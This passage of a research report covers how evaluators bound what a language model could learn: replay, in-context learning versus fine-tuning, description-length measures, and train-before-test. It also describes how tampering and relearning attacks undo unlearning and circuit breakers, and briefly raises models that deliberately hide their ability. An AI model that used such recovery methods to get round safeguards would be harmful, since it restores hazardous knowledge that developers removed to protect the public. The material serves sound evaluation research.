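Lin and colleagues came across this effect when they scaled up. Adding Active Reading text about other Wikipedia articles lowered the model's SimpleWikiQA score, even with only 16 times as many articles, less than 2% of Wikipedia. They then raised the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, and added a large amount of ordinary pretraining text. The score recovered, although the model trained on the SimpleWikiQA articles for the same number of steps as before, and they now made up just 2.5% of the training data. The higher learning rate had also damaged some of the model's earlier abilities, lowering its score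 on a second question-answering benchmark, but the pretraining text restored that score. Lin and colleagues doubt that ordinary forgetting explains everything, because the weaker versions still gave well-formed and plausible wrong answers. For example, one version was asked who won a certain award in 2010 and named someone who had won it in another year.

With these changes, training a model on all of Wikipedia raised its score on the full SimpleQA benchmark from 7.3% to 23.5%, compared with 17.1% for a Llama model with 405 billion weights. But the run processed 8 trillion tokens, more than half as many as Llama 3's pretraining. That is much more than light fine-tuning, and it would exceed most budgets an evaluator might set.

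Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, isolated the effect of replay in a controlled setting. They pretrained models with 150 million weights on web text, then fine-tuned them on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instruction-following examples, with varying amounts of web text mixed in as replay. They measured success by *data efficiency*, which is how many times as much specialized text a model fine-tuned without replay would need to predict new text of that kind equally well. A value of 2 means that replay helped as much as doubling the specialized text.

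| Special text | Gain from replay in fine-tuning | Gain from replay in mid-training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code | 1.09× | 1.53× |
| Mathematics | 1.49× | 1.85× |
| Instruction following | 1.87× | 2.06× |

The mid-training runs introduced the special text near the end of pretraining, before the original learning-rate schedule had finished. Even without replay, this was 2.8 to 9.9 times as data-efficient as ordinary fine-tuning. Kotha and Liang therefore ask developers to release a copy of the model from before the final phase, in which the learning rate falls towards zero, because they believe it would be easier to train further. If they are right, an open-weight developer who publishes such a copy raises the model's acquirable capability, and testing only the finished model would miss the increase.

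Replay helped most when pretraining had contained little or none of the special text. When three-quarters of that text was already in pretraining, replay had no effect or did harm. Replay is therefore especially relevant to unseen text, including text that a developer has filtered out. An evaluator who fine-tunes on such text alone, without replay, may get a lower bound that is too low.

Replay also helped larger models, improving the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B models by up to 4.5% on a web-navigation test and up to 2% on questions in Basque. Nobody knows quite why it works, but Kotha and Liang suggest that it steadies the first few steps of fine-tuning and keeps the model from fitting chance patterns in a small sample. However, if half the steps use old text, the run takes twice as many steps.

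### Does a model learn more from its context or from training?

Studies that directly compare learning from context with learning from fine-tuning have reached conflicting conclusions. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, used either context or fine-tuning to give Gemini 1.5 Flash facts it couldn't have seen before. Some facts were about fictional celebrities, and others used invented words, as in "femp are more dangerous than glon." The questions tested conclusions that followed from the facts but that the text didn't state in that form, such as whether glon are less dangerous than femp.

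The model reversed the celebrity facts almost perfectly with the text in context, but scored near zero after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model had learned to favour the names it had been trained to produce, whatever the question. The model also did better on simple syllogisms with the text in context. The gap was smaller on a set of 2,200 short articles about a system of invented categories modelled on real animals and objects. Fine-tuning alone gave the model some ability to reverse facts from these articles, perhaps because other statements in them supported the same conclusion. With either method, the model had difficulty when the text gave only one fact about a category, the larger category it belonged to.

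Lampinen and colleagues then had a model read the training text in context and write rephrasings, reversals and inferences, which they added to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on the enlarged set matched learning from context on some tests and beat it on others. A model can draw conclusions from text in its context that it wouldn't draw after only training on that text, and training can teach it those conclusions once they are written down. EntiGraph and Active Reading also make use of this.

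*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, April 2026) reported the opposite ranking for a different kind of learning. The study tested 18 open-weight models, with 0.5 to 13 billion weights, on artificial languages, each a set of meaningless symbol strings generated by an exact grammar. The models got up to 1,024 example strings, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data. To pass, a model had to assign higher probability to new correct strings than to strings with small grammatical errors.

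Fine-tuning did better than learning from examples in context on new strings from the same language, although a few models came close in context. On a related language with changed rules, the two methods did equally well, and both worked only if the new language was close to the original. Larger models learned better from context but no better from fine-tuning.

The difference in tasks probably explains most of the conflict. Every example of a grammar illustrates the same pattern, so repeated training on a thousand examples suits that task well. In the celebrity test, the question reverses the form in which the model was trained on the fact, so training can mislead it. Gemini 1.5 Flash may also be better at using its context than many of the small models in the grammar study. Some disagreement remains, because reversed facts also differ from the training data, and context worked better than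 training on them, while the grammar study found the two equal on inputs that differed from the training data.

Ghosh and colleagues trace many earlier disagreements to unfair comparisons. Some studies gave fine-tuning more examples than they put in the context. Others fine-tuned for only one to five passes over the data, while Ghosh and colleagues allowed up to 50 and used the best result. Many compared raw prediction scores, which aren't comparable once fine-tuning has changed the weights. Their own study equalises the data but not the computation, which happens mostly during training for fine-tuning and at each later use for in-context learning.

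Acquirable capability is the highest capability a model can reach by any method, so an evaluator doesn't need to know which of the two methods is better in general and should try each alone and both together.

### Projecting a learning curve

A training run stops at some amount of text, and it is natural to ask what more would have done. Yang and colleagues describe their EntiGraph results as *log-linear*, meaning that each doubling of the training text adds about the same number of points. They also fitted a formula to the measured scores, where x is the number of EntiGraph tokens in millions and y is the percentage of correct answers:

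y = 64.5456 − 13.8352 × 0.9989^x − 8.4705 × 0.8961^x − 3.932 × 0.0546^x

The formula gives 53.8% at 227.5 million tokens and 56.2% at 455 million, a gain of 2.4 points. If the next doubling adds the same amount, the model will score about 58.5% at 910 million tokens, after a run of roughly 83 hours instead of 41.

The shape of the formula comes from a simple model of why rewriting helps. Suppose an article links A to B and B to C, and training on it teaches only those two links. A reader could also connect A to C, and the rewritten text eventually includes that connection. If each new piece of text has a probability q of including a particular connection, the chance that the connection has appeared after t pieces is 1 − (1 − q)^t. Some connections are much more likely to appear than others, so the total is a mixture of many such curves. It rises quickly, then more slowly, and levels off when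 the text includes everything that follows from the source.

Calculating more points from the same formula shows how shaky the projection is.

| EntiGraph tokens (millions) | Score from the formula | Gain from the last doubling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14.2 | 49.1% | – |
| 28.4 | 50.8% | 1.6 |
| 56.9 | 51.5% | 0.8 |
| 113.8 | 52.3% | 0.8 |
| 227.5 | 53.8% | 1.4 |
| 455 | 56.2% | 2.4 |
| 910 (projected) | 59.5% | 3.3 |

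If the curve were exactly log-linear, the last column would be constant. The average gain over the five doublings up to 455 million tokens is 1.4 points, and extrapolating from it puts the next score at 57.6%. Extrapolating from the last doubling alone gives 58.5%, and the full formula gives 59.5%. Sampling noise adds uncertainty, since a score on 4,609 questions has a standard error of about 0.7 points. No straight line can hold indefinitely either. At 2.4 points per doubling, for example, the model would pass 100% after 19 more doublings. The formula instead levels off at 64.5%.

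Neither 58.5% nor 64.5% is an upper bound on what the model could learn. Both project the result of more of the same procedure, with the same model, style of rewriting and training settings. The EntiGraph-trained model scored 62.60% when it could also search the articles, which is above all three projections for 910 million tokens. Even without search, preparing the text another way might produce a different curve. In experiments by Lin and colleagues, scores from training on generated questions were levelling off at about 48% on SimpleWikiQA. That plateau was at least 18 points below the model's limit, because Active Reading reached 66% with the same number of words.

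## Was the model taught something new, or was hidden knowledge drawn out?

A bound should account for whether fine-tuning teaches a model something new or elicits what it already knows, because the two require very different amounts of training. If the ability was already in the weights, a handful of examples may bring it out, even if they contain none of the tested facts. If the model lacked the knowledge, the text has to supply it, and the training budget must be large enough for the model to absorb it.

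Suppose that in the invented example, the rise from 27% to 41% after light fine-tuning came mostly from learning how to answer that kind of question. Then somebody could get much of the gain without the papers, and keeping the papers away from the model would protect very little. (Unlearned models raise the same question, since knowledge that returns after a few examples was probably never gone.)

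### Counting what the model absorbs

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring the difference in bits. A model assigns a probability to every possible answer, and encoding the correct answer takes −log₂(p) bits, where p is the probability the model gave it. An answer with a probability of 1/4 takes 2 bits, and an answer with a probability of 1 takes 0 bits. Training already minimises this number of bits, so the training software usually records it.

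Imagine that Alice has a set of questions with their answers, and Bob has only the questions. They hold identical copies of a model and have agreed on every detail of how to train it. Alice encodes the first answer using the model's predictions and sends it to Bob, who decodes it with his copy. Both then train on that answer, so their copies remain identical, and Alice sends the second. As the model learns, the answers get cheaper to send. The total cost is the *minimum description length*, or MDL:

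MDL = ℓ(θ₀; x₁, y₁) + ℓ(θ₁; x₂, y₂) + … + ℓ(θₙ₋₁; xₙ, yₙ)

Here xᵢ is a question, yᵢ is its answer, θᵢ is the set of weights after training on the first i examples, and ℓ is the number of bits needed to encode an answer. The total includes the bits each answer needs just before the model trains on it.

Even the finished model can't perfectly predict every new answer. Let L(θ*) be the average cost of a new answer under the final weights θ*, which may come from several more passes over the same examples. The *excess description length*, or EDL, subtracts that remaining cost for all n examples:

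EDL = MDL − n · L(θ*)

Suppose five training answers take 2.0, 1.5, 1.0, 0.7 and 0.5 bits to encode, a total of 5.7. If the final model needs 0.4 bits for a new answer, EDL is 5.7 − 5 × 0.4 = 3.7 bits. This is the information the model took from the training answers and can use on new questions. Memorised answers contribute nothing unless they also reduce the bits needed for new answers. But EDL counts any improvement in prediction, including one that comes merely from learning to pick the longest option.

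### What the theorems guarantee

Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL is never negative on average. They assume that the training examples and test questions are independent draws from the same distribution, and that on average no training step makes the model worse on new questions. Too high a learning rate or too many passes over the data can violate the second assumption.

The first assumption is a bigger obstacle for unseen text, because scientific papers don't come from the same distribution as questions about them. EDL computed on the papers would measure how much better the model had become at predicting similar papers. An evaluator could instead compute EDL on a set of questions and answers before and after training the model on the papers. If the papers supplied the knowledge, the second measurement should look much more like elicitation.

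When the training answers are random, expected EDL is zero, provided the model starts by guessing evenly and doesn't get worse by memorising. Random answers are a useful control, because a clearly positive EDL on them would point to a mistake in the experiment.

On average, EDL/n equals the mean number of bits needed to encode an answer during the first pass minus the number needed at the end. In the example above, that is 1.14 − 0.40 = 0.74 bits. Donoway and colleagues describe EDL as an upper bound on how much the model improves. By their equations, that is true of total EDL, but EDL/n is a lower bound. In the example, the number of bits needed per answer fell by 1.6, which is between EDL/n (0.74) and total EDL (3.7).

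They also show that the difference between EDL/n and an older measure, surplus description length, approaches zero as the amount of data grows. Surplus description length subtracts the lowest loss that any setting of the weights could reach, which nobody knows for a real model. The proof assumes that training eventually finds that best setting, and it doesn't show how fast the difference shrinks for neural networks.

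EDL describes a single training procedure, so it does not give an upper bound on what a model could learn. Donoway and colleagues say it is an open question whether EDL curves can predict the highest performance a model could reach.

### Two kinds of learning curve

The paper uses toy models to show why elicitation and teaching should produce different curves. Suppose a model has learned eight methods of answering a certain kind of question and considers them equally likely to be the one the tester wants. Each method gives a different answer to the first example. The correct answer costs log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and from then on the model knows which method to use, so later answers cost nothing. EDL stays at 3 bits however many examples follow, and EDL per example is 3/n. (With yes-or-no questions a single answer carries at most 1 bit, so the model would need at least three examples.)

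For teaching, suppose the subject consists of 100 unrelated facts, and each question depends on one of them at random. An answer costs 3 bits if its fact is new to the model and nothing if the fact has appeared before. The chance that a particular fact hasn't appeared after n examples is 0.99ⁿ. The n training answers cost 300(1 − 0.99ⁿ) bits on average, and a new answer after training costs 3 × 0.99ⁿ bits, which gives

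EDL = 300(1 − 0.99ⁿ) − 3n · 0.99ⁿ

| Examples (n) | Elicitation, bits per example | Teaching, bits per example | Teaching, total bits | Teaching, cost of a new answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.00 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 2.97 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 1.6 | 2.71 |
| 50 | 0.06 | 0.55 | 28 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 80 | 1.10 |
| 179 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 162 | 0.50 |
| 500 | 0.01 | 0.58 | 288 | 0.02 |
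| 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.30 | 300 | under 0.01 |

The elicitation curve falls from the start. The teaching curve rises at first because most new questions early on concern facts the model hasn't seen, so it can rarely use what it has learned. It peaks at about 1.79 examples per fact, after which most examples repeat facts the model has already seen.

An evaluator with only ten examples would see almost no progress in the teaching case and might give up. One who started with 200 would see both curves falling and couldn't tell them apart by shape. On real tasks, a model usually learns the layout of the answers before their content, which can make teaching look like elicitation early on. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the words that contain the answer, or teaching the layout beforehand.

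*Bits That Count* (2026) applies the measure to real models on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. Elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, in some cases a few bits from one example.

### How few trained numbers are enough?

Another approach is to limit how much information training can add to the model. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper by Donoway and others, reports experiments that trained only a small, randomly chosen set of parameters and left the rest fixed. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. As the number of trained parameters grew, the share recovered followed an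 S-shaped logistic curve across several model families, sizes and types of task.

A hundred 32-bit numbers can hold at most 400 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph of plain text. That seems too little to contain a new skill, so the model must already have had most of what it needed. The argument is weaker for the 95% figure, because 10,000 such numbers can hold 40,000 bytes, enough for a long article.

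The paper presents its counts as upper bounds on the smallest number of parameters needed. Trials can establish such a bound, because one success with 100 parameters proves that 100 are enough. But a success gives only a lower bound on what the model can do with that few parameters.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026), Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 91% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after reinforcement learning that changed just 13 numbers. Those numbers took up 26 bytes, enough for 26 letters of text. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on worked answers, barely improved the model when it could change fewer than 100 numbers.

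Teaching a model something new takes more trained parameters than drawing out what it already knows. Donoway and colleagues report that methods such as LoRA fall behind full fine-tuning once the model has to absorb more than a certain amount of information per trained parameter. The limit was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits for elicitation and 1 bit or more for teaching, and it is still unclear why. At 1 bit per parameter, teaching a subject with a million bits of new information would take about a million trained parameters. A low-rank run large enough to test for hidden ability could therefore be too small to teach the subject, and its score would make the lower bound too low.

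### Giving every model the same practice

Bits and parameter counts are useful for studying one model, but comparing several is harder because some may have practised the type of test during training. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) distinguishes this from cheating, in which a developer contaminates the test by training on its actual questions. Adding many multiple-choice questions to the training data is legitimate, but it only makes the model better at multiple choice and harder to compare with other models.

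In work done largely at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, researchers gave every model the same practice before scoring it on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general and academic knowledge. Newer models had seemed better at MMLU than older ones of similar scale, but the researchers report that after this practice, old and new models followed the same scaling law. Accuracy also began to rise at a much smaller model scale. The smaller models had apparently known some of the material but had been bad at taking the test.

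Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) turned this into a general procedure in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. Train-before-test fine-tunes every model on the same practice data for a benchmark before scoring it. The researchers ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks and used Kendall's τ to measure how well the rankings agreed. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

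In a post about the work, Zhang (2026) gives an average τ of 0.52 for ordinary testing. Paper Notes' summary of the paper gives an average of 0.76 with train-before-test. If there are no ties, two benchmarks disagree on 24% of the pairs when τ is 0.52 and on 12% when it is 0.76, so train-before-test removed about half of the disagreements.

This practice removes unfamiliarity with the task and leaves differences in knowledge, as long as the practice data doesn't teach the subject. MMLU largely meets this condition because its practice questions are mostly reading comprehension and supply little of the knowledge the test covers. If practice questions on virology came with correct answers, the model would learn some virology too. Zhang and colleagues recommend ordinary testing for judging a model as it will be deployed and train-before-test for judging what it could achieve after adaptation.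 Train-before-test comes closer to measuring acquirable capability, but still gives only a lower bound.

### Practice without an answer key

Many specialised tests have no practice set, and writing one takes experts. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, describe a form of practice that needs only one labelled example. The model first trains on that example with reinforcement learning. It then answers each unlabelled benchmark question 32 times, and training rewards answers that match the most common one for that question. The model is tested after this training.

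Apart from the one example, the model is never given a correct answer. Agreement among its own attempts can make it more consistent and correct its answer format, but can't supply a fact that neither the model nor the questions contain. This makes the method better than practice with an answer key for isolating elicitation.

The rank correlation between GSM8K and MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics test, rose from 0.58 to 0.91. Wang and Heckel then compared a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned to reason better. The fine-tuned versions' average lead of 27 percentage points almost disappeared once every model had practised. DeepSeek-R1-Distill kept an advantage. Its developer had trained it on the output of a much stronger model, which may have taught it something the others lacked.

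A smaller comparison shows that scores measured before practice can be very misleading. A version of Llama 3.2 3B with some extra mathematics training scored 0.6% on a set of 500 problems, and a reasoning version of it scored 50.0%. After practice, the first model scored 40.5% and the reasoning version 46.3%. The original scores came from other papers, which may have used different test settings, and the reasoning version scored lower in the new test. But the gap narrowed almost entirely because the weaker model gained about 40 points.

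The method also worked on a medical test in which models diagnose patients from their records. Google's Gemma-3-1B went from 21.9%, which is worse than guessing, to 42.3%. MedGemma-3-4B went from 69.4% to 86%, and two small Qwen3 models came close to the doctors' score.

Because the models were trained on the questions they were later tested on, Wang and Heckel checked for overfitting by training on only half of a mathematics test. Scores on the two halves were almost the same. Using a different labelled example changed the result by less than one point, whereas using a different set of 1,000 examples for supervised training changed it by more than 16. In one timing test, the method took 6.6 times as long as ordinary testing, and supervised training took 32 times as long.

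Majority voting can fail badly when a model starts out too weak. Without the labelled example, Qwen2.5-1.5B learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its answers, because an answer that is given every time always matches the majority. Voting also doesn't suit programming tasks, where correct programs can look quite different from each other. A model that deliberately hides its ability might not respond to practice in the usual way.

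An evaluator could run this practice before and after training the model on unseen text. In the invented example, suppose practice alone raises the closed-book score from 27% to 36%, while training on the papers and then doing the same practice raises it to 45%. The 9-point difference is a much better estimate of what the model learned from the papers than the original jump from 27% to 41%.

### When a model knows the parts but not how they combine

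A model may know all the components of a subject and still fail at tasks that combine them. Donoway and colleagues report that training models on a component skill, such as multiplication, before the target task turned a teaching curve into an elicitation curve and reduced the information needed by a factor of about 10 to 100. Whether a task requires teaching depends on what the model has already learned, so a paper that is enough for one model can be nearly useless to another.

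A small amount of information can still be new. Suppose a model knows all ten steps of a fabric-dyeing recipe but not their order. There are 3,628,800 possible orders, so if they all seem equally likely to the model, identifying the right one takes about 22 bits. That is as much information as the answers to 11 four-choice questions on which the model can only guess. One worked example would supply the order, and EDL per example would then fall just as it does in elicitation, even though the model had never seen the order. EDL measures how much the model absorbed, so an evaluator needs other evidence to decide whether the knowledge was hidden or missing. For setting a bound, the small amount of information needed probably matters more than whether the change is called teaching or elicitation, since any text that gives the order would be enough.

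Averages can also hide an important gain. If a new fact saves 3 bits on 1% of the questions, it raises the average improvement by only 0.03 bits. That would be easy to overlook, even if the fact supplied the one missing step in a dangerous task.

Model size further complicates the distinction. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that fine-tuning on 29 worked solutions from DeepSeek R1 restored much of the reasoning performance of a 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model. The versions with 1.5 and 7 billion weights gained little or got worse, even though they became better at predicting held-out solutions. Because EDL depends on how well a model predicts such solutions, it could be positive for a model that hadn't improved at the task.

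The same 7-billion-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reached 91% on GSM8K after reinforcement learning changed 13 numbers. On six harder mathematics benchmarks, changing 196 numbers kept 87% of the gain. The two papers may have used different tasks, but a failed attempt with 29 examples is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

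## Does unlearning leave a model that would have to learn again from nothing?

Unlearning appeals to developers because it is usually a short fine-tuning run on the finished model, whereas retraining a large model without the hazardous text would cost about as much as training it the first time. If unlearning worked completely, the model would be like one that had never seen the text, and anyone who wanted the knowledge back would have to teach it from scratch. But most methods that researchers have tested leave much of the knowledge in the weights, and a little further training makes it usable again.

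### How RMU and circuit breaking work

Both methods use two collections of text. The *forget set* covers the subject the developer wants removed, and the *retain set* covers things the model should still know. They also act on the model's *representations*, the lists of numbers its layers compute for each token.

Li and colleagues introduced *Representation Misdirection for Unlearning*, or RMU, along with the WMDP benchmark. The developer picks a layer and a random direction u. When the model reads text from the forget set, training pushes the representation h of each token towards a large multiple of u by minimising

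‖h − c·u‖²

where c is a large constant. On the retain set, training keeps the representations close to what they were. The later layers then receive much the same noise whatever the hazardous sentence was about, so the model can't produce a sensible answer.

*Circuit breaking* redirects the representation instead of scrambling it. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, found that RMU's constant needs a lot of tuning and that a random target isn't necessary. Their main version, *representation rerouting*, compares h with h₀, the representation that the original model computes for the same text, and minimises

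max(0, cos(h, h₀))

The cosine is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, and training stops pushing them apart once it reaches 0. Zou and colleagues designed the method to stop a model partway through a harmful answer, whatever the prompt. On Llama 3 8B, it cut the average rate of harmful answers from 38.1% to 3.8% across ten test conditions. Those conditions varied the prompt or interfered with the model's internal state, but none retrained the weights.

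A model can satisfy both formulas by disrupting its representations whenever the subject comes up, even if the facts stay stored in other weights.

### Bringing back facts that the new text doesn't contain

Suppose somebody fine-tunes an unlearned model on text related to the subject that doesn't contain or imply the tested facts. If the model can then state those facts, they must have remained in its weights after unlearning.

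In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, an early study of this kind, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) used several methods to unlearn the biology and cybersecurity material behind WMDP from two open-weight models. They then fine-tuned the models on general paragraphs that GPT had written from public articles, after checking that none directly answered a test question. The test used 70 WMDP questions without the answer choices, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10. One model averaged 1.27 after unlearning by *gradient ascent*, which trains a model to predict the forget set badly. Fine-tuning on the public material raised its average to 6.2. In a variant that used LoRA for the unlearning, the model scored 5.92 before unlearning, 1.67 after it and 5.2 after relearning.

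These scores mix knowledge with fluency. The unlearned model's answers could be garbled, and almost any ordinary text might have taught it to write sentences again, raising its score even if some of the facts were wrong. Hu and colleagues also ran tests with a single correct answer, which avoid this problem. In one, they made a model unlearn *Harry Potter* text, then fine-tuned it on excerpts after removing every sentence that mentioned Hermione Granger. In another, the model had to recall the title of an invented author's book after fine-tuning on material about the author's other books. The model produced the missing name or title more than 70% of the time when the unlearning had been light, and less often when it had gone further.

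A toy experiment suggests why this happens. The researchers trained a model on lists of first names in which "Anthony Mark" appeared as a pair, made it unlearn the lists, and then fine-tuned it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". When the pair had appeared seven times in each original list, the model produced "Mark" after "Anthony" in 8% of trials after 7 steps, 48% after 12 and 100% after 17. When it had appeared only once, the model never did. Unlearning had made both names less likely but left the link between them intact. The fine-tuning text also had to be related to the lists, since lists of women's names brought the pair back in only 20% of trials and gibberish in 9%.

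Hu and colleagues easily got a model unlearned with RMU to answer multiple-choice questions about the subject correctly again, but they couldn't get it to complete sentences about the subject.

### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, turned the idea into a general test. They start from a strict definition of removal, which requires zero *mutual information* between the unlearned weights and the answer, meaning that the weights reveal nothing about it. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 and the model had learned that date instead, complete unlearning should leave weights that don't predictably differ from those left after unlearning the real date.

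Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so researchers estimated it. They took a set of facts that don't help anyone guess the others, made the model unlearn all of them, retrained it on four-fifths, and tested it on the remaining fifth. Each fifth had 157 questions. The facts came from dates of twentieth-century events, from MMLU, and from a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed. The researchers used plain text to make Llama 3 8B unlearn the facts, and multiple-choice questions to retrain and test it.

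The main measure was the *recovery rate*, the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. It was at least 88% for RMU and the two other methods tested, when unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. The measure slightly overstates recovery because it doesn't correct for guessing. If the original model scored 65% (an invented figure), a model that only guessed would have a recovery rate of 38%, and a rate of 88% would mean that the unlearned model had recovered about 80% of the original's accuracy above chance.

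The test works only if retraining on some facts doesn't teach the model the others. Deeb and Roger checked this with randomly generated names and birth years. A model that had never seen these facts was trained on some of them and scored at most 31.2% on the rest, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

The results were more encouraging when the researchers first fine-tuned the model on the birthdays and then unlearned them, with recovery rates below 35% for two of the three methods. Knowledge from a recent fine-tuning run may be more superficial and easier to erase than knowledge from pretraining. TOFU, a standard benchmark for unlearning, consists of invented authors whom the model learns about by fine-tuning, so a method that does well on it may do much worse on virology learned in pretraining.

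A low recovery rate is weaker evidence than a high one. Deeb and Roger point out that if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not recover the rest. The test also doesn't work for a skill such as programming, which doesn't divide into independent facts.

### Sixty-five models and eleven attacks

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared eight unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B Instruct. They saved 65 models with different strengths of unlearning, then tried to recover the biology knowledge with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of *tampering*, which changes the weights or internal representations directly. The table gives WMDP biology scores for some of the methods. It also gives scores out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of longer written answers, to show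 whether the model could still write.

| Model | After unlearning | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, no unlearning | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Circuit breaking had the best overall balance between forgetting the subject and keeping other abilities, and prompt attacks hardly affected it. An evaluator using only prompts would have measured a biology score of 28%, less than half the score after tampering. Fine-tuning was especially effective, and Che and colleagues report that 16 steps were enough to undo leading methods.

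The apparent exception, TAR (Tamper Attack Resistance), produced a model that could barely write. That model scored 36% on this test, while always picking the longest answer scores 46%.

The fine-tuning text in this study included biology papers from the forget set, so the models could in principle have learned facts from them. Sixteen steps is very little training for that, but to be sure, we would need to know how fast a model that has never seen the material learns it.

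### How fast would an ignorant model learn?

Relearning speed is hard to interpret by itself. If an unlearned model recovers a subject in 100 steps, the knowledge may still have been there, or the subject may just be easy to learn. Deeb and Roger say the main problem with measuring relearning time is the lack of a reliable baseline.

The right baseline is a model trained without the forget set, which this literature calls a *retrained* or *oracle* model. If the oracle and the unlearned model receive the same fine-tuning, whatever the oracle learns shows what the new text can teach. Anything more that the unlearned model recovers must come from something that unlearning did not remove.

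The retrained control is useful even when the new text contains none of the tested facts. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) studies models of *knowledge graphs*, which store facts as links between items. After fine-tuning on other facts, even the retrained model recovered some forgotten links, presumably because it could infer them. Without that model, the researchers would have counted all of the recovery as failed unlearning.

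*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest demonstration that a model can keep a head start after unlearning. The researchers trained a small model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and an oracle on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's output probabilities on text in both languages until the two were almost indistinguishable. Judged by behaviour alone, this is the best result unlearning could achieve. But when both models were fine-tuned on Korean, the bilingual one learned it much faster. The same happened with a model that had previously learned multiplication and division. No closed-book test could have told the models apart before fine-tuning, although one could learn far more from the same small amount of training.

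A third model, which started from random weights and learned to copy the oracle's outputs, relearned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. This copying into fresh weights, called *distillation*, evidently passed on the oracle's behaviour without the hidden knowledge. Distillation also worked, though less well, when the model copied was an ordinary unlearned one.

Training from random weights takes a lot of compute, so Lee and colleagues also tried partly overwriting the unlearned model's weights with noise and then repairing the damage by distillation. More noise made the model more resistant to relearning but took more compute to repair. At its strongest, this method matched the oracle's resistance with 60% to 80% of the compute of retraining. On WMDP, with the open-weight Gemma 2 2B, it slowed relearning but also lowered the MMLU score by almost 5 points. The researchers blame the very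 short repair, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. So unlearning can leave a model that has to learn again from close to nothing, but in these experiments that took most of the compute retraining would have.

### Methods that resist relearning

Researchers have also looked for cheaper answers. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, give a geometric explanation of why unlearning is so easy to undo. A model's representations vary a lot along a few directions that many texts share, and only slightly along many others. Unlearning mostly changes the few dominant directions, and so does relearning. By their approximation, the share of the change along direction k that n steps of relearning reverse is

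1 − exp(−c·σₖ²·n)

where σₖ² is the variance along that direction and c is a constant. Take two directions, one with 100 times the variance of the other. By the time relearning has reversed 90% of the change along the first, it has reversed only about 2% along the second.

Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), therefore removes the dominant directions before computing the unlearning objective, so that most of the change falls on the minor ones. They tested it with Deeb and Roger's procedure on Llama 3.1 8B. In the table, "MLP Breaking" is an unlearning method similar to circuit breaking, and CIR is an earlier technique that removes the dominant directions from each training update.

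| Method | Biology, unlearned | Biology, after relearning | Cybersecurity, unlearned | Cybersecurity, after relearning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 64.0% | – | 57.6% | – |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9% | 58.8% | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| with MCU | 29.1% | 57.5% | 26.0% | 52.0% |
| with CIR | 22.1% | 29.7% | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| with CIR and MCU | 22.8% | 26.4% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

A biology score of 26.4% after relearning is close to chance, and the model's MMLU score fell by less than a point. This is a big improvement on the methods of 2024. Most of the improvement comes from CIR, since MCU alone barely helped. If the held-out set was about as large as Deeb and Roger's, the standard error is over 3 points, so the further gain from MCU on biology could be noise, though the gain on cybersecurity is larger. The results also depend on how many directions the method removes. With two instead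 of eight, the biology score after relearning was 36.7%.

By the formula alone, the minor direction would recover too, given 100 times as many steps. Xiao and colleagues argue that it wouldn't recover in practice, because the training signals from different examples cancel out along minor directions. Their analysis treats training as approximately linear, which is doubtful over a long run.

Other new methods have had mixed results. Models unlearned with the method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) relearn more slowly than those unlearned with older methods, but not as slowly as a retrained model. The unlearning in *BLADE* (2026) still weakens after a single pass over the forgotten data. In *Spectral Unlearning* (2026), the best variant stayed close to the retrained model throughout relearning, though the relearning used only a tenth of the forget set.

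### What ten passes bring back

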